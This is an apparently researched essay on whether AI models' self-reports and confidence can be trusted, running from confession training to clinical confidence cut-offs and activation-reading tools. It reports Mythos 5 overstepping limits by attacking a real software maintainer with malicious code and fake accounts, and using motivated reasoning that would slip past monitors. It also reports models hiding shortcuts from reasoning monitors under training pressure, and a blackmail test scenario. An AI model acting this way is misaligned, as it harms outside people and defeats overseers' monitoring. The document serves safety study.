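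The denial was false, but this alone doesn't show that the agent knew it was false. On long tasks, agents periodically replace their work history with a summary and continue from there, a step called compaction. If the summary omits an act, the agent may later deny it because it no longer has a record of it. To tell a lie from a gap in the record, investigators would have to check whether the text available to the agent when it answered still contained any trace of the act.

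### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. After giving its main answer, the model is prompted for a second output, called a confession, in which it should report whether it followed its instructions.

Training rewards the confession only for its honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward it gained by cheating. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they took.

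A simplified example shows why the separation matters. Suppose a model earns one point for a program that passes its tests, and it cheats by writing the expected results into the program. It can earn another point for a confession that the judge considers honest. If the judge sees through a false denial with probability p, the expected totals are

confess: 1 + 1 = 2

deny: 1 + (1 − p) = 2 − p

If the rewards are kept separate, confessing earns more than denying whenever the judge has any chance p, however small, of catching the lie. If p is zero, confessing and denying earn the same, and the training doesn't favour the truth. Suppose instead that the model loses the point for the program if it confesses or if the judge catches it. Confessing then earns 1 point and denying earns an average of 2(1 − p), so confessing is better only if p is above one half.

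Barak and colleagues hypothesize that this training will produce "maximally honest confessions". They argue that models are less likely to find ways to cheat a reward for honesty than the ordinary reward for a task. This is plausible where a judge can compare the confession with a record of what the model did. Scoring confidence with a Brier reward is easier because it requires only an answer key.

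In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. They looked at four kinds of misconduct: inventing facts, ignoring instructions, pursuing hidden aims and exploiting flaws in the grading. The model often confessed to misconduct that it had concealed in its main answer. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, it broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

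That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. If the model misbehaved in half of the tests, it did not confess to about 9% of its misconduct, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it did not confess to 44%. The figure also needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, as do results on injected concepts.

Confessions can't help with errors that a model hasn't noticed. An assistant that firmly believes a wrong dose is correct would honestly report no errors. The method isn't meant to prevent misconduct either, since it leaves the reward for cheating in place. The clinic's manager would learn in the morning that the assistant had changed a prescription, but the patient may already have taken the tablets.

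### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

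During that run Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, it was mistaken about the facts, and better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the situation with simulated tools, so the model's actions couldn't affect anyone. They started from the compaction summary written just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some replays they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was allowed.

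With about four additions, Mythos 5 replied more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still kept attacking in every replay. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays. So a direct prohibition was far more effective at preventing attacks than facts from which the model could have inferred that it shouldn't attack.

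Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) gave answers that clearly conflicted with their behaviour.

A model's answer to a direct question shows that it can judge its conduct when asked, but not that it knew it was doing wrong at the time. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replays that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have considered such harm. That would be a failure of monitoring, whereas recognising the harm and continuing anyway would be a failure of control. Kumaran and colleagues examined Gemma's hidden states and showed that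 it evaluated its trivia answers before anyone asked it to. Similar experiments on a model in the middle of an attack would help to show whether it had already judged the attack harmful.

Some models considered the harm and then found a reason to dismiss it. In one replay, Opus 5 noted the risk of harming real people, investigated further and decided that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence either way.

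Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the model to carry on. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects the motive is to complete the task.

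The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person, so a model that reached this conclusion had good arguments for it and little need for bad ones. A fairer test would include simulated targets. If Mythos 5 recognised them as simulated for sound reasons and rarely used bad arguments to call them real, we could be more confident that it favours whichever conclusion lets it continue. The team also found that the model called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without any evidence for it, and this is harder to explain in another way.

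Reasoning of this kind is a problem for self-reports because it makes a control failure look like an honest mistake. In a confession, Mythos 5 might truthfully describe every action and still say that the target was part of the exercise. Such reasoning can also mislead an automatic monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in a similar incident inside Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning justified its actions.

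The behaviour also appeared when the team ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which attacking an outsider was out of bounds. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never did so. They may be better behaved, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

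The models' reasons for not completing an attack also matter. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete one, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning makes that result less reassuring. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task, which gives more reason to expect them to hold back when there are no such obstacles.

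Almost all of this evidence comes from what models wrote, either in their reasoning or in reply to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify such material, but say they couldn't have understood the incident without it.

### How a penalty can spoil a report

Training can make this written reasoning much less useful as evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run, not part of any model that Google released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with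 shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% fairly measures how much they increased. About 11 of these were silent and 89 were open. By the end there were 126, about 46 silent and 80 open. Someone who counted only the open ones would have seen a fall of about a tenth, and someone who counted the telltale words a fall of 61%. Both would have concluded that the model was behaving better when it was taking more shortcuts.

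Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But this doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as training went on.

The model didn't need to intend any of this. It can avoid a penalty that depends on what its reasoning contains by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and leaving out a few words is often easier than solving a hard problem properly. The same would happen to the clinic's assistant if the manager marked it down whenever it admitted in its summary that it hadn't opened a file.

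The more shortcuts a model leaves unmentioned in its reasoning, the weaker its silence is as evidence of good conduct. Suppose that the model takes a shortcut in one job in ten and never mentions one it didn't take. When it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, a job with no mention of a shortcut has about a 1% chance of containing one. When it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the chance is about 4%. If it mentioned none of them, the chance would be 10%, and reading the reasoning wouldn't help detect shortcuts.

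In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that including a monitor of a model's written reasoning in the training reward can produce better agents when optimization pressure is low. As thezvi recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models learn to hide their intent when the pressure is high enough. Thezvi's rule is to train only on the result and never on the signal people use to catch misbehaviour.

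Confession training seems to break this rule, since it applies a reward directly to a report. But it rewards the model for telling the truth about its conduct, whereas Google's accidental penalty discouraged any mention of a shortcut. This advantage holds only where the judge can detect a shortcut. Otherwise, a confession that omits the shortcut scores as well as one that admits it, or better if the judge thinks the admission is mistaken. Confessions should therefore be more reliable about misconduct that somebody could have found anyway than about misconduct that only the model could reveal. They would probably become even less reliable if developers started to punish what models confessed to, because that would again discourage models from admitting shortcuts.

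## When is a model's confidence reliable enough to act on?

An honest report can still be wrong too often to act on. Even if the clinic's assistant reports its confidence as honestly and accurately as it can, the manager still has to decide which answers can be sent without a nurse's review. An answer with 90% confidence might be good enough to send if it is about vitamin tablets, but not if it is about blood thinners. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. So reliability depends on both the model and its particular use, including the questions, the prompt and the consequences of errors.

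### Where to set the threshold

Let B be the benefit of sending a patient a right answer, and C the harm of sending a wrong one, in the same units. Count a referral to the nurse as zero for now. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected value of sending it is

pB − (1 − p)C

which is above zero when

p > C / (B + C)

Kalai and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers follow the same reasoning, with lost points in place of harm. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%, and if it does 99 times as much, 99%. So the manager's proposed 90% cut-off implies a judgement about harm, even if nobody at the clinic made it deliberately. Who should make that judgement is a question of accountability. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on systems that may refuse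 to classify an input.

A referral is rarely worth exactly zero. If the nurse's reply is worth v on average, after accounting for her time and the delay, the threshold becomes (C + v) / (B + C). With B = 1, C = 9 and v = 0.5, it rises from 90% to 95%. The more useful her reply is, the more reliable the model's answer must be to justify skipping the referral. If the alternative is no answer at all, v may be negative and a lower threshold could be reasonable.

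The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, so that it can be used as p. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, sending one has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. The clinic can correct for miscalibration by checking a sample of answers, measuring how often they are right at each level of stated confidence, and setting the cut-off where accuracy is high enough.

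An assistant could also ask the patient for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests this separately from handing the case to a clinician, because a choice between only answering and abstaining treats the two as the same. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that ibuprofen is safe for a patient, and asks whether she has kidney disease. The reply raises its confidence to 98% three times in four, and otherwise lowers it to 26%. With B = 1 and C = 9, answering immediately has an expected value of −1. Asking first, and answering only if confidence rises, has an expected value of 0.75 × (0.98 − 0.02 × 9) = 0.6.

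### Coverage and selective risk

The manager also needs to know what a cut-off does to the clinic's answers as a whole. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and the cut-off divides them like this:

| | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to patients | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Referred to the nurse | 400 | 188 | 47% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Coverage is the share of answers that the system sends, here 60%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 2%. The nurse reads 60% fewer answers and still sees 94% of the mistakes, though 212 of the answers she reads are correct. With B = 1 and C = 9, sending all the answers would have a total value of 800 − 1,800 = −1,000, while sending only the 600 has a value of 588 − 108 = 480.

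Selective risk is an average, so it can be low even when answers just above the cut-off are often wrong. If the 50 least confident of the 600 answers contained six of the 12 mistakes, sending those 50 would have a value of 44 − 54 = −10. The manager should then raise the cut-off, even though the overall selective risk of 2% seems acceptable.

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports a system's accuracy at different confidence cut-offs. In one group of patients, the system's recommendations were 97% accurate when it kept the most confident 14% of cases, and 94% accurate when it kept 33%. Out of 1,000 cases, that is about four mistakes in 140 and 20 in 330, so the extra 190 cases contained about 16 mistakes, an error rate of around 8%. A hospital deciding whether to loosen the cut-off should look at this rate rather than the 6% error rate across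 all 330 cases.

Some referrals are unavoidable however good the confidence signal is. If a model's overall error rate μ is above the target α, Kotte shows that the system must refer at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its cases. For the clinic's assistant, with μ = 20% and α = 2%, this is about 18%. A perfect signal would refer 184 wrong answers and nothing else. The assistant refers 400, so most of the nurse's remaining work comes from the signal's failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues estimate that the loss of right answers becomes negligible, under 5%, only when the type-2 area reaches about 0.95.

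The manager can also use the floor as a quick first check. On Natural Questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time on average, so they would have to refer at least 78% of questions to meet a 10% error target. A clinic with a floor that high needs a better model, and work on the confidence score would be wasted.

### What a test can guarantee

Suppose the clinic fixes its cut-off in advance, and a pharmacist then checks 300 answers that passed it and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were e, the chance of finding no mistakes would be (1 − e)^300, which is about 5% when e is 1%. So the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no mistakes. For the 600 answers with 12 mistakes, the observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 3.2%.

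This calculation requires the 300 answers to be independent draws from the questions the clinic will face. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions would be much weaker evidence. The marking must also be accurate, because at such low error rates a few marking errors can dominate the result.

The bound no longer holds if the clinic chooses its cut-off using the same answers. Say the manager tries 20 versions of the system, each with a true error rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 answers without a mistake. If the results were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did so, and she would pick that one. Different cut-offs applied to the same answers give overlapping results, so the chance would be lower in practice, but she could no longer claim 95% confidence. The simplest remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of answers and test it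 on another.

Conformal risk control, which takes its name from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), lets the clinic choose a cut-off and get a guarantee from a single set of n marked answers. Let L_i(λ) be 1 if answer i passes the cut-off λ and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The clinic picks the lowest cut-off for which

(Σ_i L_i(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next answer as a mistake, as a precaution. With 12 mistakes sent in 1,000 questions, the left side is 13/1,001, so this cut-off meets a target of 1.3%. The method then guarantees that the chance of sending a wrong answer to the next question is at most α, on average over the sets of marked answers the clinic might have drawn.

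*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the method's assumptions. The old and new questions must be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same mix and that their order carries no information. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and it must never rise as the cut-off becomes stricter. The method doesn't require the model's confidence to be good, but if it is poor, the system refers more answers.

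The guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, which here is 12 in 1,000. A patient who receives an answer cares more about selective risk, the share of the answers given that are wrong, which here is 12 in 600, or 2%. The theorem doesn't cover selective risk, because it can rise as the cut-off becomes stricter. If a higher cut-off removed 100 right answers and no wrong ones, selective risk would rise to 12 in 500, or 2.4%.

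Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a weaker guarantee for this case:

selective risk ≤ α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the chosen cut-off can move in the confidence ranking when one answer is left out, and E[K] is the average of K over possible datasets. With a 2% target, 1,000 marked answers and an E[K] of 5, the guaranteed limit is about 3%. If the model ranks its answers sensibly, the cut-off should barely move. But the clinic would have to estimate E[K] from its data, so its guarantee would depend partly on that estimate.

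The error rates that researchers have achieved on real questions are still far from what a clinic needs. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) set a target error rate of 15% among accepted answers for two small open models. On medical exam questions, their method met the target on average, with 13.8% wrong, and accepted 59% of the answers. On questions about a passage of text, it accepted 46%. Their guarantee holds only as the number of marked answers grows without limit.

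Kotte used stricter methods, which start at the highest confidence cut-off, test each lower one in turn and stop at the first failure. These methods give a guarantee that holds with 90% probability. The best method could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target. This was mostly because the models were wrong too often to meet the targets, which ranged from 5% to 20%. Across five repetitions, only one of 409 certificates failed on new data.

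### When the questions change

None of these guarantees holds once the mix of questions changes. Suppose the clinic tests its assistant on adults' questions and gets a selective risk of 2%. A nearby children's practice then closes, and its patients move to the clinic. If a fifth of the answers the assistant sends are now for children, and 15% of those are wrong, selective risk rises to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%. This can happen with the same cut-off and without any unusual confidence numbers. Training the assistant to judge itself may not help, because Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence follows accuracy less closely on unfamiliar topics.

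A guarantee on the overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group, even when nothing has changed. If 570 of the 600 answers were for adults and contained three mistakes, while 30 were for children and contained nine, the overall error rate would still be 2%, but the rate for children would be 30%. A clinic that cares about children's doses has to collect enough cases to test them separately.

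Kotte tested cut-offs chosen on one dataset by applying them to another, such as a different set of trivia questions. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. These were severe tests, because the models got at least 40% of every new dataset wrong. In milder tests, where Kotte split datasets by publication date or source, a fixed cut-off still missed its target in 15 of 25 cases. Continually adjusting the cut-off in response to observed errors reduced this to one of the 25, but didn't fix the 14 severe failures.

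A monitor that sent an answer only when it could certify the current error rate had no violations in the 16 transfers. It needed feedback on whether each answer was right, including the answers it held back. Kotte proves that a system that gets feedback only on the answers it sends cannot keep such a guarantee under arbitrary change, unless it sends nothing.

The clinic has the opposite gap in its feedback, because the nurse reads the referred answers but nobody checks the ones that went straight to patients. The clinic would have to keep checking a random sample of those. At 30 a week, it would take ten weeks to collect 300, and a change in the questions could do a lot of damage in that time.

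### When the prompt changes

A small change in how the clinic asks for confidence can also move answers across the cut-off. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, how likely each answer was to be right. They then reworded the request, or asked for the chance of being wrong and subtracted it from 100%. These changes shifted confidence by an average of four to eight percentage points and moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a cut-off of 80%.

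At the clinic, 40 to 90 of every 1,000 answers would change sides because someone had edited a sentence. Rewording raised DeepSeek's type-2 area from 0.92 to 0.94 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.96 to 0.93. In this small experiment, 9% is nine answers, and each model made fewer than ten mistakes. Sonnet also ran with its default randomness, so some of its changes might have appeared even if the team had repeated the question unchanged.

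Agreement between repeated answers wasn't a safe substitute. For four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Confidence stated together with the answer, before any rewording, separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with areas of 0.96 and 0.94. This is encouraging for clinical use, but trivia may be an easy case, and these areas also rest on a handful of mistakes.

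*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of ten confidence methods on 11 models, found most of the methods fairly robust to rewording. The two results are compatible because a shift of a few points looks small on average but still changes the decision for any answer near the cut-off.

Xia and colleagues were more worried by methods whose confidence hardly changes when the answer does. They simulated a confidence score that depends only on how hard each question is. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its type-2 area was 0.83, which would look excellent in most papers. Yet it would assign the same confidence to a right dose and a wrong dose given in answer to the same question. The clinic can test for this by swapping in wrong answers and checking whether the assistant's confidence falls.

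### When the model is compressed

Operators often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. They usually check that it still answers well, but *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) notes that they rarely make its confidence a main concern.

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions in its 16-bit form and in a compressed form of about five bits. When four topics were ranked by M-ratio, the rank correlation between the two forms was zero. Arts and literature had the highest M-ratio in the 16-bit model (1.54) and the lowest in the compressed one (0.61). When the topics were ranked by type-2 area, the order was the same in both forms.

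The reshuffling probably comes from the measure used, the M-ratio. Cacioli now rejects the M-ratio for open-ended questions like these, and it is unstable at the low values of d′ found here. The type-2 areas moved by at most 0.04, and part of that could be chance, since the model picked its answers with some randomness.

Even if the area is stable, the clinic may need a new cut-off. If compression lowered every confidence value by five points, their order and therefore the area would stay the same, but many answers would drop below 90% and go to the nurse. If it raised them, more mistakes would reach patients. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually changed little and tended to fall slightly at four bits, with larger drops for some combinations of model and dataset. This is mildly reassuring, since a fall in confidence mostly means more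 work for the nurse. But the clinic should rerun its marked questions on the exact version it will use, and again whenever the supplier changes it.

### Evidence from medicine

Clinical tests give little support for using a model's stated confidence to decide whether to act on its answers without local checks. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, the best models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy on problems that called for flexible reasoning, and smaller models were even more overconfident. The researchers measured confidence by how well repeated answers agreed, so the overconfidence was not limited to the numbers that models state.

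*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no relationship between models' stated certainty and their accuracy when explaining radiology results to patients, with a correlation of at most 0.12. The models presented 88% of the errors that received the worst score with high confidence. The figure was 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 94% for GPT-4o mini. Accepting only high-confidence explanations would therefore have let most of the worst errors through.

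Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general agent tasks outside medicine. Calibration had clearly improved in the recent models. But a cut-off depends mostly on a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures, which had improved on customer service tasks but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the latest models were worse.

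Recent medical studies also suggest that models abstain in the wrong places, or not at all. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and models judged answers to clinical questions and could abstain. The physicians abstained more as the questions got harder, but the two models that agreed with them most never abstained. This doesn't prove that those models monitored themselves badly, since they may have had few mistakes to flag, but a clinic would have no abstentions to help it decide which judgements to check. A literature review in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes that abstention is almost unrelated to accuracy in medical models.

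*Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests stated confidence on brain scans, also describes a comparison of nine confidence methods on medical images. The methods differed most on high-confidence answers, the ones a clinician would act on. A score averaged over all answers, such as the type-2 area, can miss this difference, so the manager should compare methods by their error rates on answers above her intended confidence cut-off.

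### How people read a model's confidence

A patient who receives an answer usually sees fluent text and no probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge such text. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

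On the multiple-choice questions, people thought the models were right much more often than they were. People were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the models' own probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. So the models had useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey. The researchers chose questions spread evenly over the models' confidence levels, which made mistakes unusually common and probably increased the overestimate.

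In a second experiment, the team varied how the explanations began ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and used three lengths. People were more confident when the wording was more certain, as they should have been. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A patient may therefore trust a wrong answer with a long explanation more than a right answer with a short one.

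Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's own confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but it is a simulation made from existing trials, and no participant used a system that consistently worded its answers this way. The matched wording also didn't lead to better decisions. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate with it, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to correct a doubtful answer. Unlike them, a patient told that the assistant is unsure about ibuprofen can call the clinic.

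The nurse reads the model's text too. She knows far more than the participants did, but a long and confident explanation could still mislead her. Suppose she misses one mistake in ten. When she read all 1,000 answers, 20 of the 200 mistakes reached patients. With the cut-off, she never sees 12 of the mistakes and misses about 19 of the 188 she is sent, so about 31 reach patients. Patients would be no worse off than before only if she missed at most about 4% of the mistakes she is sent. She might manage it, since she has 400 answers to read instead of 1,000 and knows that nearly half are wrong, but the clinic would have to measure this as well.

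## How can outsiders verify a model's self-monitoring?

The clinic's manager could ask the assistant whether its confidence ratings are trustworthy, but the assistant would have to use its self-monitoring to answer, so if that is poor, the answer may be wrong too. Suppose half the assistants on the market monitor themselves well, and 95% of those answer "yes," as do 80% of the rest. A "yes" then raises the chance that the clinic's assistant monitors itself well from 50% to only 54%.

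Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, has a section where Claude reviews the assessment. Claude's objections could be useful because people can check them on their merits. Its approval is much less useful, since a model that was hiding something would probably approve too. Outsiders need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion of itself, and how much they can get depends on their access.

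### Tests and records

A blind test needs the least access. The clinic asks the assistant questions through the ordinary service, and a pharmacist marks the answers without seeing the assistant's stated confidence. A second pharmacist re-marks a sample, because faulty marking can distort the result, as it did in Cacioli's study. The test can show whether confidence predicts correctness on questions like these, but not how the model arrives at its confidence.

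Such tests fail when they are too easy. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that the tasks could not put an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). A test of self-monitoring has a similar problem if the model makes so few mistakes that the test can't show whether its confidence drops when it is wrong. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with a patient.

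Developers therefore also monitor real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests. An outsider who wants to do this needs the operator's logs. To check whether the model's confidence is justified, they also need a way to find out which answers were right. Logs can show how the system performed for its users and whether it opened the files it reported reading. But they may be incomplete, and people may search them badly.

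Both problems can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the real internet. The search found three cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it missed a further set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found those transcripts in August because they were collecting files to share with METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

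### Planted properties and internal readings

Tests and logs can't show whether a model's report about an internal state is true, because neither records the state. Researchers who can train the model can plant a property in it and see whether the model reports it, as Plunkett and colleagues did with randomly chosen decision weights. They can also use planted properties to test an inspection tool, because they know what it should find. But a tool that finds planted properties may still miss ones that arose in ordinary training.

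Researchers who can read a model's hidden states can compare them with its self-report, as Miao and Ungar did for confidence. If the two don't match, the error may be in the reading rather than the self-report. A probe also detects only the property researchers trained it to detect, so it won't reveal anything they hadn't thought of.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove this restriction by translating hidden states into English. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers. If the description leaves out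 something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, since it has never met a hidden state in place of a word. The team therefore started by training both copies on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They then trained the two together on a large number of hidden states. At each step, they adjusted the reconstructor to come closer to the originals and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the descriptions that had led to good reconstructions. The measure of success is

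reconstruction score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average hidden state, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training gave 0.6 to 0.8.

### An unspoken belief about being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, a description of its hidden states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the description is accurate, the model had a belief about its situation that nobody could have learned from its written reasoning.

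To measure such beliefs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model judge whether any token's description showed awareness of being tested. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the models never mentioned it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% for ordinary chats.

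The low percentages mean little on their own, because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. A judge that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The method flagged two of 50 real programming sessions, both about designing tests, but with so few sessions the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The gap between 26% and 1% is much harder to explain as noise.

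Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so the team checked whether the measurements changed when the belief should have changed. They made three comparisons:

- Tests generally produced more measured awareness than real use.
- Adding a vector for "being tested" to the hidden states raised measured awareness on all six tests where the team tried it, and subtracting the vector lowered it.
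- Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a lab, lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged. Several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The vector experiment is the least informative about the model's ordinary beliefs, because a tool that reads hidden states should find a signal that researchers put there. The realistic prompts are better evidence, but they changed the text as well as any belief the model held, so the verbalizer might partly be describing text that looks like an exam. The team designed the judge to ignore descriptions that only mention an exam-like format, but found this distinction hard to draw.

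Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that measured awareness rises and falls with the model's belief that it is being tested, not that 26% is the true rate. The measured rate can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, and it found no sign of awareness even in tokens right next to an open remark about being tested.

Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested has two problems. The team points out that the model might form that view only when asked, as Mythos 5 may have done when judging its attack. Asking also relies on the model's honesty, which brings back the original circularity.

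### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the hidden state, and a false description can do that. When the team gave the method a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle, but the claim still pointed the reconstructor towards the right subject. Across many texts, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved.

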